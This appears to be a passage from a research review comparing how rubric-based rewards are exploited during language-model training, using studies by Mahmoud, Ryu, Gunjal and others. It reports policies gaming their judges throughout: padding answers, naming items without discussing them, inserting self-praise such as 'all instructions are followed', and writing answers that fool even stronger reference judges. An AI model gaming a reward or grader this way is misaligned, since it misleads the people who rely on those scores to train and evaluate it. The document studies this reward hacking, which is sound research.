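The 39% at the start is mostly the judge's ordinary error. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria. By the panel's count, the untrained model met only about a quarter of the rubric, so more than a third of the judge's credits were already wrong. Training added the rise from there, which shows that a smaller share of the policy's gains is real, but not that it is gaining wrong credits faster. If the policy gained 100 wrong credits and 156 genuine ones in one period, the rate would be 39%. If it gained another 100 wrong credits but only 54 genuine ones in a later period of the same length, the rate would be 65%, even though it gained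 wrong credits at the same pace.

Larger policies did no better. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the rate again started near 39% and rose about 25 points. The stall also appeared on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 grading answers to 1,000 conversations. The weak-judge policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The 25% stated in the paper's text doesn't match its scores.) The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

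The flat rate under the strong judge is harder to interpret, because the panel can be wrong too. Experts had labeled about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in medicine and about as many in science. Against these labels, the panel members had macro-F1 scores, which weight met and unmet criteria equally, between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, so the expert labels give little reason to trust the panel over it when the two disagree. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5. But the labeled answers came from GPT-4 models, and a judge may do worse on answers from a policy trained against it.

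The panel could also share some of the training judge's errors, which would make the exploitation rate too low. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors in training, describes an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger reference judge. These policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

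The judges may also have made errors because each graded a question's whole rubric in a single call. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), every tested model became less accurate when one call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. But when Mahmoud and colleagues checked this on the medical labels, grading each criterion separately changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

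A more controlled experiment supports the idea that policies learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known flaw by adding a bonus for answers with a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for the answer itself. They tested four features on two datasets, and in six of the eight cases the policy learned to collect the bonus, after 68 to 478 steps. The total reward kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two cases the policy did not learn to collect the bonus, perhaps because its answers rarely had the feature. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

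### Three kinds of undeserved credit

To find out how the training judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 read both sides' explanations and described each mistake in a sentence, without mentioning the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types. The examples below are invented and use the earlier question about a mother with chest pain.

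| Mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says to call an ambulance and not to drive her to the hospital | "Call an ambulance." |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | States that this may be a heart attack | "Call an ambulance and have her chew an aspirin." |
| Matching the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | Says that aspirin slows clotting | "Aspirin will ease the pain." |

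The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both made the different types of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect general limits of checking rubrics with a model. That is plausible, but the same two models described and sorted all the cases, which could make the two judges' mistakes look more alike than they are.

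The proportions also barely changed during training. The policy therefore seems to have written more and more material that nearly meets a criterion, rather than discovering one special trick, as it did in the bonus experiments. A lenient judge accepts much of this material.

### The self-internalization gap

The exploitation rate is expensive to measure, since three frontier models have to grade every criterion at every test. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't:

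1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to a question.
2. With the rubric still there, calculate the probability that the policy assigns to each answer, as an average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one).
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answers.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and average the differences over all the answers and 300 questions.

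In symbols, with $o$ standing for an answer written with the rubric in view,

$$\Delta = \operatorname{average}\big[\ell^{\text{without rubric}}(o) - \ell^{\text{with rubric}}(o)\big]$$

The gap is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the policy is given the rubric. A gap of −0.5 would mean that removing the rubric multiplies the probability of a typical token by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. As the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it, the gap approaches zero.

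This works only if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good. They did in the weak-judge medical run, where the panel scored them 0.75 before training and between 0.79 and 0.83 afterward. Answers written without the rubric never scored above 0.38. So the untrained model could already meet about three quarters of the rubric when shown the criteria, and training recovered only a small part of that ability.

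In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With weak judges, the gap peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop. However, stopping on time would have improved the panel's score only slightly. In the medical weak-judge runs with three sizes of policy, the checkpoint that the training judge scored highest had a panel score between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best. The checkpoint chosen by the gap was at most 0.13% below the best.

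The gap also can't capture qualities that the rubric leaves out, because it measures progress toward answers that fit the rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, which would normally be a good sign, but that checkpoint lost to the untrained model when the judges didn't have the rubric.

### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final model from the strong-judge medical run with the untrained model on 500 questions. Going by the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

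Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 questions. On 304 of these, the panel's majority preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it. The reverse happened on only 8. The same judges made both comparisons, so a weak judge can't explain the conflict. The more likely cause is a rubric gap, an aspect of quality that no criterion covers.

When judging without the rubric, the three panel members also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table shows their average ratings, with changes calculated before rounding.

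| | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The overall rating also fell in the other three runs, and it fell further with weak training judges. In medicine it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. (These figures seem to come from GPT-5.4 alone, which would explain why the strong-judge medical figure isn't 1.02.) Even in the strong-judge science run, where the rating fell least, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

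The conflict was much weaker on HealthBench questions. Leaving out ties again, the panel's majority preferred the trained model on 68% of questions with the HealthBench rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 57% without them. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's rubrics, which penalize faults more. But the model never trained on those rubrics, so they can't explain why its quality fell less on those questions. A more likely reason is that its answers grew less there, to 1.7 times their original length rather than 2.8 times.

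### Rewarding what an answer contains

Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, while absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented detail. A language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical questions into these types. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Criteria requiring the answer to state a fact made up almost half of the total.

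The imbalance is understandable because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should include, but not all the ways an answer might ramble or mislead.

After training, the policy met 42.5% of the presence-based criteria by weight, up from 27.6%. For absence-based criteria, the figure fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These points are easy to earn because a sentence advising the reader to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer. The score for specific facts, which depends on the policy's knowledge, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

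During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each question's answers across training and found that meeting more presence-based criteria correlated with longer answers (0.53), more factual claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but hardly at all with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). The extra false claims therefore seem to come from making more claims at about the same error rate.

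The fall in factual correctness could come from answers making more claims, even if each claim is as reliable as before, because the judges' rating scale counts errors. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5, and one with five or more gets a 1. If one claim in 15 is wrong, an answer with 30 claims has two errors and gets a 5, while an answer with 75 claims has five errors and gets a 1. Counting errors is reasonable for medical advice, since a patient might act on any of them.

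The two kinds of score conflict even on correctness. After training, the panel found slightly more of the correctness criteria met when it used the rubric (39.1% by weight, up from 36.2%), but the same judges rated factual correctness lower when they graded without it. Perhaps a judge checks for errors less carefully when "contains no incorrect statements" is one of two dozen items than when it is told to count false claims.

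### Why an omitted quality suffers

Training on a rubric can make a policy worse at qualities the rubric leaves out. If qualities compete for the same limited resource, rewarding some of them takes resources away from the rest.

Suppose a policy has 12 units of effort to spend on an answer. Readers value relevant facts, warnings, clear structure and accuracy. Each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, so each extra unit adds less. The rubric lists all of these except accuracy.

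| Stage | Effort on each listed quality | Effort on accuracy | Rubric score | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 6 | 4.24 | 6.69 |
| Early in training | 3 | 3 | 5.20 | 6.93 |
| Later | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.61 | 6.84 |
| Fully optimized | 4 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Moving effort from accuracy to a listed quality always raises the rubric score, so the process stops only when no effort goes to accuracy. The value to the reader rises at first, because the untrained policy put too little effort into the listed qualities, and then falls below where it started. Real training runs can follow the same curve. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a quality score not used in training rose and then declined while the training score kept improving.

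Giving accuracy a small weight doesn't help much. Because each score grows with the square root of effort, the effort that maximizes the rubric score is proportional to the square of the weight. If accuracy had 8.6% of the weight and the other three qualities shared 90.2% equally, accuracy would get about 0.3 of the 12 units of effort. The value to the reader would be 6.5, still below the starting point.

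Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, observed something similar in training. They trained Qwen3-4B on chat questions whose rubrics included some criteria on conciseness. The total rubric score rose while the score on those criteria steadily fell. The policy still ended up better than it began, with its win rate on Arena-Hard v2 rising from 61.8% to a peak of 70.8% and averaging 67.4% late in training. This corresponds to the "later" row of the table, not the last one.

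Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the argument. Their model describes the world by a number of attributes, all of which a person values, and gives an optimizer a proxy that covers only some of them. They assume that:

- The person's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- A resource constraint limits which combinations are possible, and every attribute uses some of the resource. At the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
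- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The proxy is continuous, increases with every attribute it covers and never changes, and the optimizer pushes it toward its highest possible value.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it a little would free some of the resource for a listed attribute and raise the proxy, so the process couldn't have settled.

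The minimum might still be tolerable, but a second theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to or below any given level, however low. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for each level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this situation. In the square-root example, the loss stops at 6.00 only because effort on accuracy can't go below zero.

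The assumptions fit conciseness almost by definition, because each added fact makes the answer longer. They fit accuracy less well, because a model can become more accurate and more complete at once, and a correct fact often earns rubric points. Training also stops after a limited number of steps, and the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues included a small penalty for drifting away from the untrained model. The theorem therefore explains why training tends to reduce a quality the rubric omits, but it can't predict how much of that quality a particular run will lose.

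### Can the rubric-free judges be trusted?

The case for a rubric gap depends on the judges who didn't have the rubric, and no people checked their verdicts. The expert labels tested the panel on individual criteria, so they support the panel's findings about verifier failure but don't show that it can tell which of two whole answers is better.

As precautions, Mahmoud and colleagues used judges from three companies and showed them each pair in both orders. All the judges preferred the untrained model, each on 68% to 73% of questions. But the judges' instructions weren't neutral about length. They had to rate conciseness and relevance before giving an overall rating, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The trained model's average across the four qualities other than conciseness fell by only 0.26, while its overall rating fell by 1.02. How bad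 the trained model looks depends heavily on how much a reader minds length.

*Rubric Dropout* argues against blaming the judge's bias, because a biased judge would lower the whole quality curve by a constant amount rather than make it turn downward during training. That would rule out a fixed bias against the policy's style, but not a bias against length, which would lower the curve further as the answers grew.

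Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, reproduced the reversal with the same policy, data and judge instructions but a different training judge. When GPT-5.4 judged without the rubric, the trained model's win rate against the untrained one was 3.1% in medicine and 38.6% in science. Its medical answers were nearly four times as long, and the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%.

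However, the same study shows how much such verdicts can depend on the judge's instructions. Another medical model in the study, trained with a reward that also penalized faults, wrote answers almost three times as long as the untrained model's. Its win rate was 20.7% with Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and 88.6% with instructions from an earlier study. Ryu and colleagues did not test the model with the 3.1% win rate using the earlier study's instructions, so nobody knows whether it would still lose.

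Criteria written by physicians give firmer evidence, at least for medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics and tested it against HealthBench criteria it hadn't trained on. Its score on the ordinary HealthBench rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On a separate set of criteria that groups of physicians had agreed on, which test whether the answer suits the user's situation, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0, though an AI judge still did the grading. Told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

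Length alone doesn't seem to explain that drop. When the researchers halved the limit on answer length, the answers became 42% shorter but the score barely changed, from 26.0 to 27.1. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't completely rule out length as a cause.

The reversal is less consistent outside medicine. In the same study, two judges compared trained and untrained models in four subjects without a rubric. The table shows how often the untrained model won, excluding ties and cases where the verdict changed with the order of the answers.

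| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the judges reached nearly opposite conclusions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers, apparently because they were more complete, even though it had detected their padding. When it checked for repetition and unhelpful material separately, almost none of the trained model's answers passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. In writing, both judges preferred the trained model almost every time, although no rubric for writing can be complete either, so an incomplete rubric doesn't always lead to worse answers.

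The original runs also don't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues call this part of their evidence correlational. They ran each training setup only once and didn't change the rubrics to test this.

Later experiments changed the rubrics, with disappointing results. Ryu and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. The trained model's win rate against the untrained model rose only from 3.1% to 4.3% in medicine and from 38.6% to 42.5% in science. Giving more weight to the existing absence-based criteria raised the medical win rate to 8.5%. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding one criterion, which asked for an answer that stays in scope and suits the user, recovered about 8 of the 28 points lost on the physicians' criteria.

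One possible reason is that a criterion like "every part is needed" is all or nothing. If all 16 answers to a question fail it, the policy learns nothing from it, because training depends on differences between the answers. The added criteria may also have carried too little weight, as in the square-root example. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead favors the explanation that the main problem is adding up separate criterion scores, which lets a policy make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting easy, less important ones.

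## Overall scores and summed criteria compared as training rewards

The medical policies that lost to their untrained versions were trained on summed criteria. This doesn't prove that summing caused the losses, because a policy trained on overall scores might have done just as badly. A fair test has to change only the reward.

### Over-optimizing a single score

Before rubrics, developers usually trained chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between answers and scores each new answer with a single number. It has no list of criteria, so it can learn to reward any feature that was common in the preferred answers. Gunjal and colleagues name response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. The chatbot can then get a higher score by writing longer answers, even if people don't want them.

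In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained policies on an imperfect learned copy of it. As *RubricArmor* (2026) summarizes the result, training past a certain point lowered the gold score. Later researchers combined several reward models so that a policy couldn't score well by exploiting the flaws of only one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that this reduces the gaming but doesn't eliminate it.

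AI judges that give single ratings have the same weakness. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its ratings from 0 to 9. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three policies. When the small judges rated without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their training judge, while their ratings from GPT-OSS-120B rose and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting away from the untrained model did not prevent it either.

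Liu and colleagues also tried whole-rubric scoring. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each question, and the 14-billion-parameter judge saw it both during its own training and when rating the policy. The rubric made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers, but the policies still over-optimized against it. With the rubric, the judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.88 to 0.90, and from 0.42 to 0.61 in a version without the special training.

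A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted how well it held up in training. A reasoning judge with only 4 billion parameters agreed with GPT-OSS-120B less well, at 0.86, yet policies trained with it kept improving by GPT-OSS-120B's ratings. As mentioned earlier, these policies had learned to mislead the stronger judge too. So a single rating can be gamed with or without a rubric, and using a stronger judge may only change which judge is misled.

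### Ratings with and without a rubric

In the most widely cited comparison of this kind, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model on several rewards. One set of runs used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no criteria | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Whole-rubric rating, rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
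| Whole-rubric rating, rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Whole-rubric rating, rubric written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without the reference answer helped about as much as the reference answer did without a rubric, and combining the two helped most. Part of the 12-point lead over plain ratings therefore comes from expert information that the plain judge was not given.

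The best reward in the table is still an overall score, because the judge read the criteria and returned one number. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a reward that adds up separate scores for each criterion. They found that scoring the whole rubric at once worked best overall, and they called fixed weighted sums potentially brittle. Their choice of weights may be one reason. Under the instructions for writing the rubrics, an answer missing an essential item is invalid, but the formula gives essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, so meeting one important item and one optional item fully makes up for missing an essential one.

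HealthBench may also favor the rubric-trained models. It scores answers against a list of criteria, and a policy trained on such lists has practiced covering the items on them. A policy trained on plain ratings might have learned to write short answers that suit the user, and HealthBench would give little credit for that. In the main medical comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded both training and the test, so any grading errors the policies had learned to exploit could have raised their test scores too.

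Two other results from the same work are less affected by the first problem, or at least show how much the lead depends on the setup. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions with no rubric, the policies trained with whole-rubric scoring beat those trained on plain ratings by up to a relative 7%. When Gunjal and colleagues trained on synthetic medical rubrics with four different judges, the lead over plain ratings on the medical test was between 0.1 and 4.7 points, much less than 12.

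### The same criteria under different rewards

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps the criteria the same and changes how they are turned into a reward. It calls the two HealthBench scores described earlier "coverage" (the score on the ordinary rubrics) and "appropriateness" (the score on the criteria that groups of physicians agreed on).

The policy in the main runs was Qwen3-4B, trained for 300 steps with eight answers per question. A model from ByteDance's Doubao family gave the rewards, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the results. The figures for trained models are averages of three runs.

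| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong drift penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Whole-rubric rating | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
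| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Whole-rubric scoring recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum lost, and it also raised coverage. The method in the next row recovered 8.9 points. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups without rewording them, and an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Results varied between runs, but the worst grouped run (31.9) beat the best weighted-sum run (28.4). The larger Qwen3-8B scored 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training with the weighted sum and 47.6 after training with whole-rubric scoring.

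In ProRubric, the study's proposed method, a model sorts the criteria into groups, rewrites each group as a short description, and adds a failure clause, a condition that voids the whole group. For a question from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups. The group on recognizing an emergency fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation. ProRubric did no better on appropriateness than asking for one rating.

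Strict all-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem to explain the improvement. A version of ProRubric that gave each group partial credit, on four levels, reached 36.3, and a version with a single group reached 36.9. None of the better rewards has the judge score each criterion separately and a formula add up the scores.

The other rows test rival explanations. Shorter answers barely helped, and whole-rubric answers scored much higher than the additive ones despite being almost as long. Adjusting the weights didn't help at all, even though the new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, gave none to formatting items and duplicates, and penalized recommendations of needless tests.

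A strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model restored most of the lost appropriateness, but only about a third of the gain in coverage remained. Weaker penalties lowered coverage and left appropriateness at about 26 to 28. Stopping early wouldn't have helped much either. When the researchers repeated the additive runs with more checkpoints, appropriateness on a smaller set of questions fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

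### Edits before any training

If using the summed criteria scores as the reward encourages bad behavior, the reward should already be higher for such behavior before training. To test this, the researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, edited them to resemble what trained policies do, and recorded the change in reward (out of 100).

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Whole-rubric rating | All-or-nothing groups | ProRubric |
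|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unwarranted, risky test | +0.3 | −4.5 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase that keeps the meaning changes every reward by about one point, so changes of that size tell us little. Dropping in a name raises the summed score by 7.3 points, and raises the other rewards much less or not at all. This is good evidence that the summed score rewards padding.

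The last row fits the argument less well. Deleting the most important advice barely lowered the score under any of the rewards, including the two meant to penalize a critical omission heavily. This is probably because most of the untrained model's answers already failed the group containing that advice, so they had no credit from that group to lose. Grouping reduces the reward for filler, but it penalizes omitting the key advice only when the rest of the group is nearly complete.

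### Why a sum invites compensation

The study's account of these results is compensation, in which the policy makes up for a missed important criterion by meeting easier ones. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the policy's answer meets criterion $i$, let $w_i$ be the criterion's weight, and let $W$ be the total weight, with all weights positive. Under a sum, the expected reward and the gain from making one criterion more likely are

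$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{sum}}] = \frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{sum}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{W}$$

Meeting a criterion adds a fixed number of points, regardless of how hard the criterion is or what else the answer contains. In the car-accident rubric, listing urgent warning signs is worth 10 points, and stating that the pain followed a car accident is worth 8. The user had already mentioned the accident, so the policy can earn those 8 points by repeating what the user said.

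In an all-or-nothing group $G$ with total weight $w_G$, the answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion. If the chances are independent, they multiply:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_G] = \frac{w_G}{W}\prod_{j \in G} p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_G]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_G}{W}\prod_{j \in G,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

Now the gain from improving on one criterion is proportional to the chance that the other criteria in its group are all met. Suppose the chest-pain rubric had three criteria of equal weight, all in one group.

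| Criterion | Chance of being met | Rate under a sum | Rate in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance immediately | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Suggests aspirin, if she has no allergy | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Says to keep her at rest | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |

Advice to rest is easy to add, so suppose that a given amount of training could raise its chance by 0.10 or raise the chance of the ambulance advice by 0.04. Under the sum, the advice to rest would add 0.033 to the expected reward and the ambulance advice would add 0.013, so training would favor the advice to rest. In the group, they would add 0.015 and 0.018, so training would favor the ambulance advice.

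The product can leave the policy with little or nothing to learn from. If the policy had only a 0.05 chance of meeting each of the first two criteria, improving either would raise the expected reward at a rate of just 0.045, because the other would almost always be unmet. Even with the chances in the table, an answer meets all three criteria only 13.5% of the time, so in 31% of cases none of eight answers would earn a reward and the policy would learn nothing from the question. In practice, when ProRubric put all the criteria in a single group, about two thirds of the sets of eight answers received identical rewards and so taught the policy nothing.

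This account does not easily explain why adjusting the weights failed. In the example, tripling the ambulance item's weight would reverse the order even under a sum (0.024 against 0.020). Perhaps the critical criteria in the real rubrics were more than three times as hard to improve. The policy may also never have had to choose between the key advice and the easy points. By writing a longer answer, it could work on the key advice and still collect all the easy points, which raise the reward under any positive weights.

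### Missing criteria or additive scoring

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed the reversal they found on what the rubrics left out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the summing of criterion scores. The later study tested a remedy for each problem, separately and together, so the two can be compared directly. One remedy was the extra criterion described earlier, which asks for an answer that stays in scope and suits the user, and the other was whole-rubric scoring.

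| Appropriateness after training | Weighted sum | Whole-rubric rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 26.0 | 36.7 |
| Extra criterion added | 34.2 | 44.1 |

The extra criterion adds 7 to 8 points with either kind of scoring, and whole-rubric scoring adds 10 to 11 points with either list. The gains from the two remedies are nearly additive, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. With both remedies, the policy still scores 10 points below the untrained model.

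Additive scoring explains why answers earn reward by naming things, and why the same criteria do less damage when the judge scores them in groups. The list of criteria stayed the same, so a missing criterion can't explain that difference. But no way of combining the criteria can penalize padding if none of them forbids it. Missing criteria therefore explain why every reward in the study still encouraged long answers, and why models trained with grouped or whole-rubric scoring also ended up below the untrained model.

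But neither remedy completely isolates its cause. A judge that gives one rating can apply unwritten standards. In the editing test, the whole-rubric reward fell by 4.5 points when an answer recommended an unwarranted test, although no criterion in the original list forbade it. So some of the benefit of whole-rubric scoring probably comes from the judge filling gaps in the rubric. Grouping with the original wording is a cleaner test of aggregation, but it also reduced the number of verdicts from about thirty to a handful, which may have made the judge more accurate.

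The extra criterion is also an imperfect test, because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. The training judge also applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of cases in which the judge had failed the untrained model on this criterion, and found 52% of those verdicts unwarranted. The criterion seems to have worked mainly by discouraging long responses.

Judge error adds to both problems. A second Doubao model, from the same family as the training judge, credited physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet. This happened with 27.5% of criteria before training and 44% to 46% after additive training. That looks like verifier failure, which Wang and colleagues deliberately produced by giving a judge known flaws. Policies can also praise their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) flagged answers from rubric training that claimed to be correct or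 to satisfy the rubric. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when a judge regraded them and had to quote supporting text for each criterion.

The choice of grader changes how large these effects look.

| Judge of appropriateness | Untrained | Weighted sum | Whole-rubric rating | All-or-nothing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 21.6 | 22.4 |
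| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 77.8 | 73.9 |

All three judges ranked the untrained model first and the weighted sum last. By Doubao-lite's scores, whole-rubric training did almost no harm, while by the other two judges' scores it recovered a little under 40% of the loss from weighted-sum training. Doubao-lite's scores are the least trustworthy because it is the judge most likely to share the training judge's errors. Without a rubric, the judges disagreed on whether ProRubric had improved on the untrained model. Excluding ties and unstable verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers in about two thirds of medical comparisons, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

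Outside medicine, the evidence against summing criteria is mixed. To compare subjects, the researchers measured appropriateness with four general criteria, such as dealing with the main request first and avoiding repetition. Additive training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Whole-rubric scoring recovered most of the loss in dialogue. In science, whole-rubric scoring and grouping the original criteria each recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

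The science rubrics had about 7.5 criteria per question instead of roughly 30, and many of the criteria required steps in a derivation, which a policy can't supply by naming something. In 195 of 300 science answers, adding a name left the additive reward unchanged. The additive reward still favored extra material that was correct but unrequested, so the answers grew longer. The study does not explain the improvement in writing.

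One result suggests that the rubrics are not harmful in themselves. The dataset included answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric. When Qwen3-4B was trained to imitate these answers, without any reward, it scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric on coverage. It lost 5.7 points on a medical multiple-choice exam. The comparison isn't controlled, because the model learned from other models' answers instead of its own attempts, but it shows that a model can gain coverage without losing appropriateness.

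No study has trained one policy on plain ratings and another on summed criteria and compared their appropriateness. The evidence against summing criteria comes from comparisons with whole-rubric and grouped scoring. Liu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, four times as long as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did. Their results are a reason not to assume that a plain rating would have done better, or that whole-rubric scoring would stay ahead over longer training.

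### How strict the combination should be

*AdvancedIF* (2025) supports strict scoring for a different task, following detailed instructions. It trained Llama 4 Maverick with either a reward equal to the share of criteria met or an all-or-nothing reward given only when every criterion was met. The all-or-nothing reward led to an average score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for the share of criteria and 51.4 for the untrained model. On complex single requests, training on the share of criteria lowered the model's score from 60.7 to 49.8.

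The test counted an answer as successful only if it met every criterion, which favors the strict reward. Even so, training on the share of criteria met scored higher on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4 against 56.4). The model also learned to game the strict reward early in the work by adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The researchers then trained the judge and added a criterion against such self-assessments.

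*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes a trade-off between all-or-nothing rewards, which are sparse because most answers earn nothing, and rewards based on the share of criteria met, which are ambiguous because very different answers can earn the same score. Summed scores can also stop distinguishing between answers at the top of the scale. In *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers to a question earned full rubric credit 41.2% of the time at one point in training.

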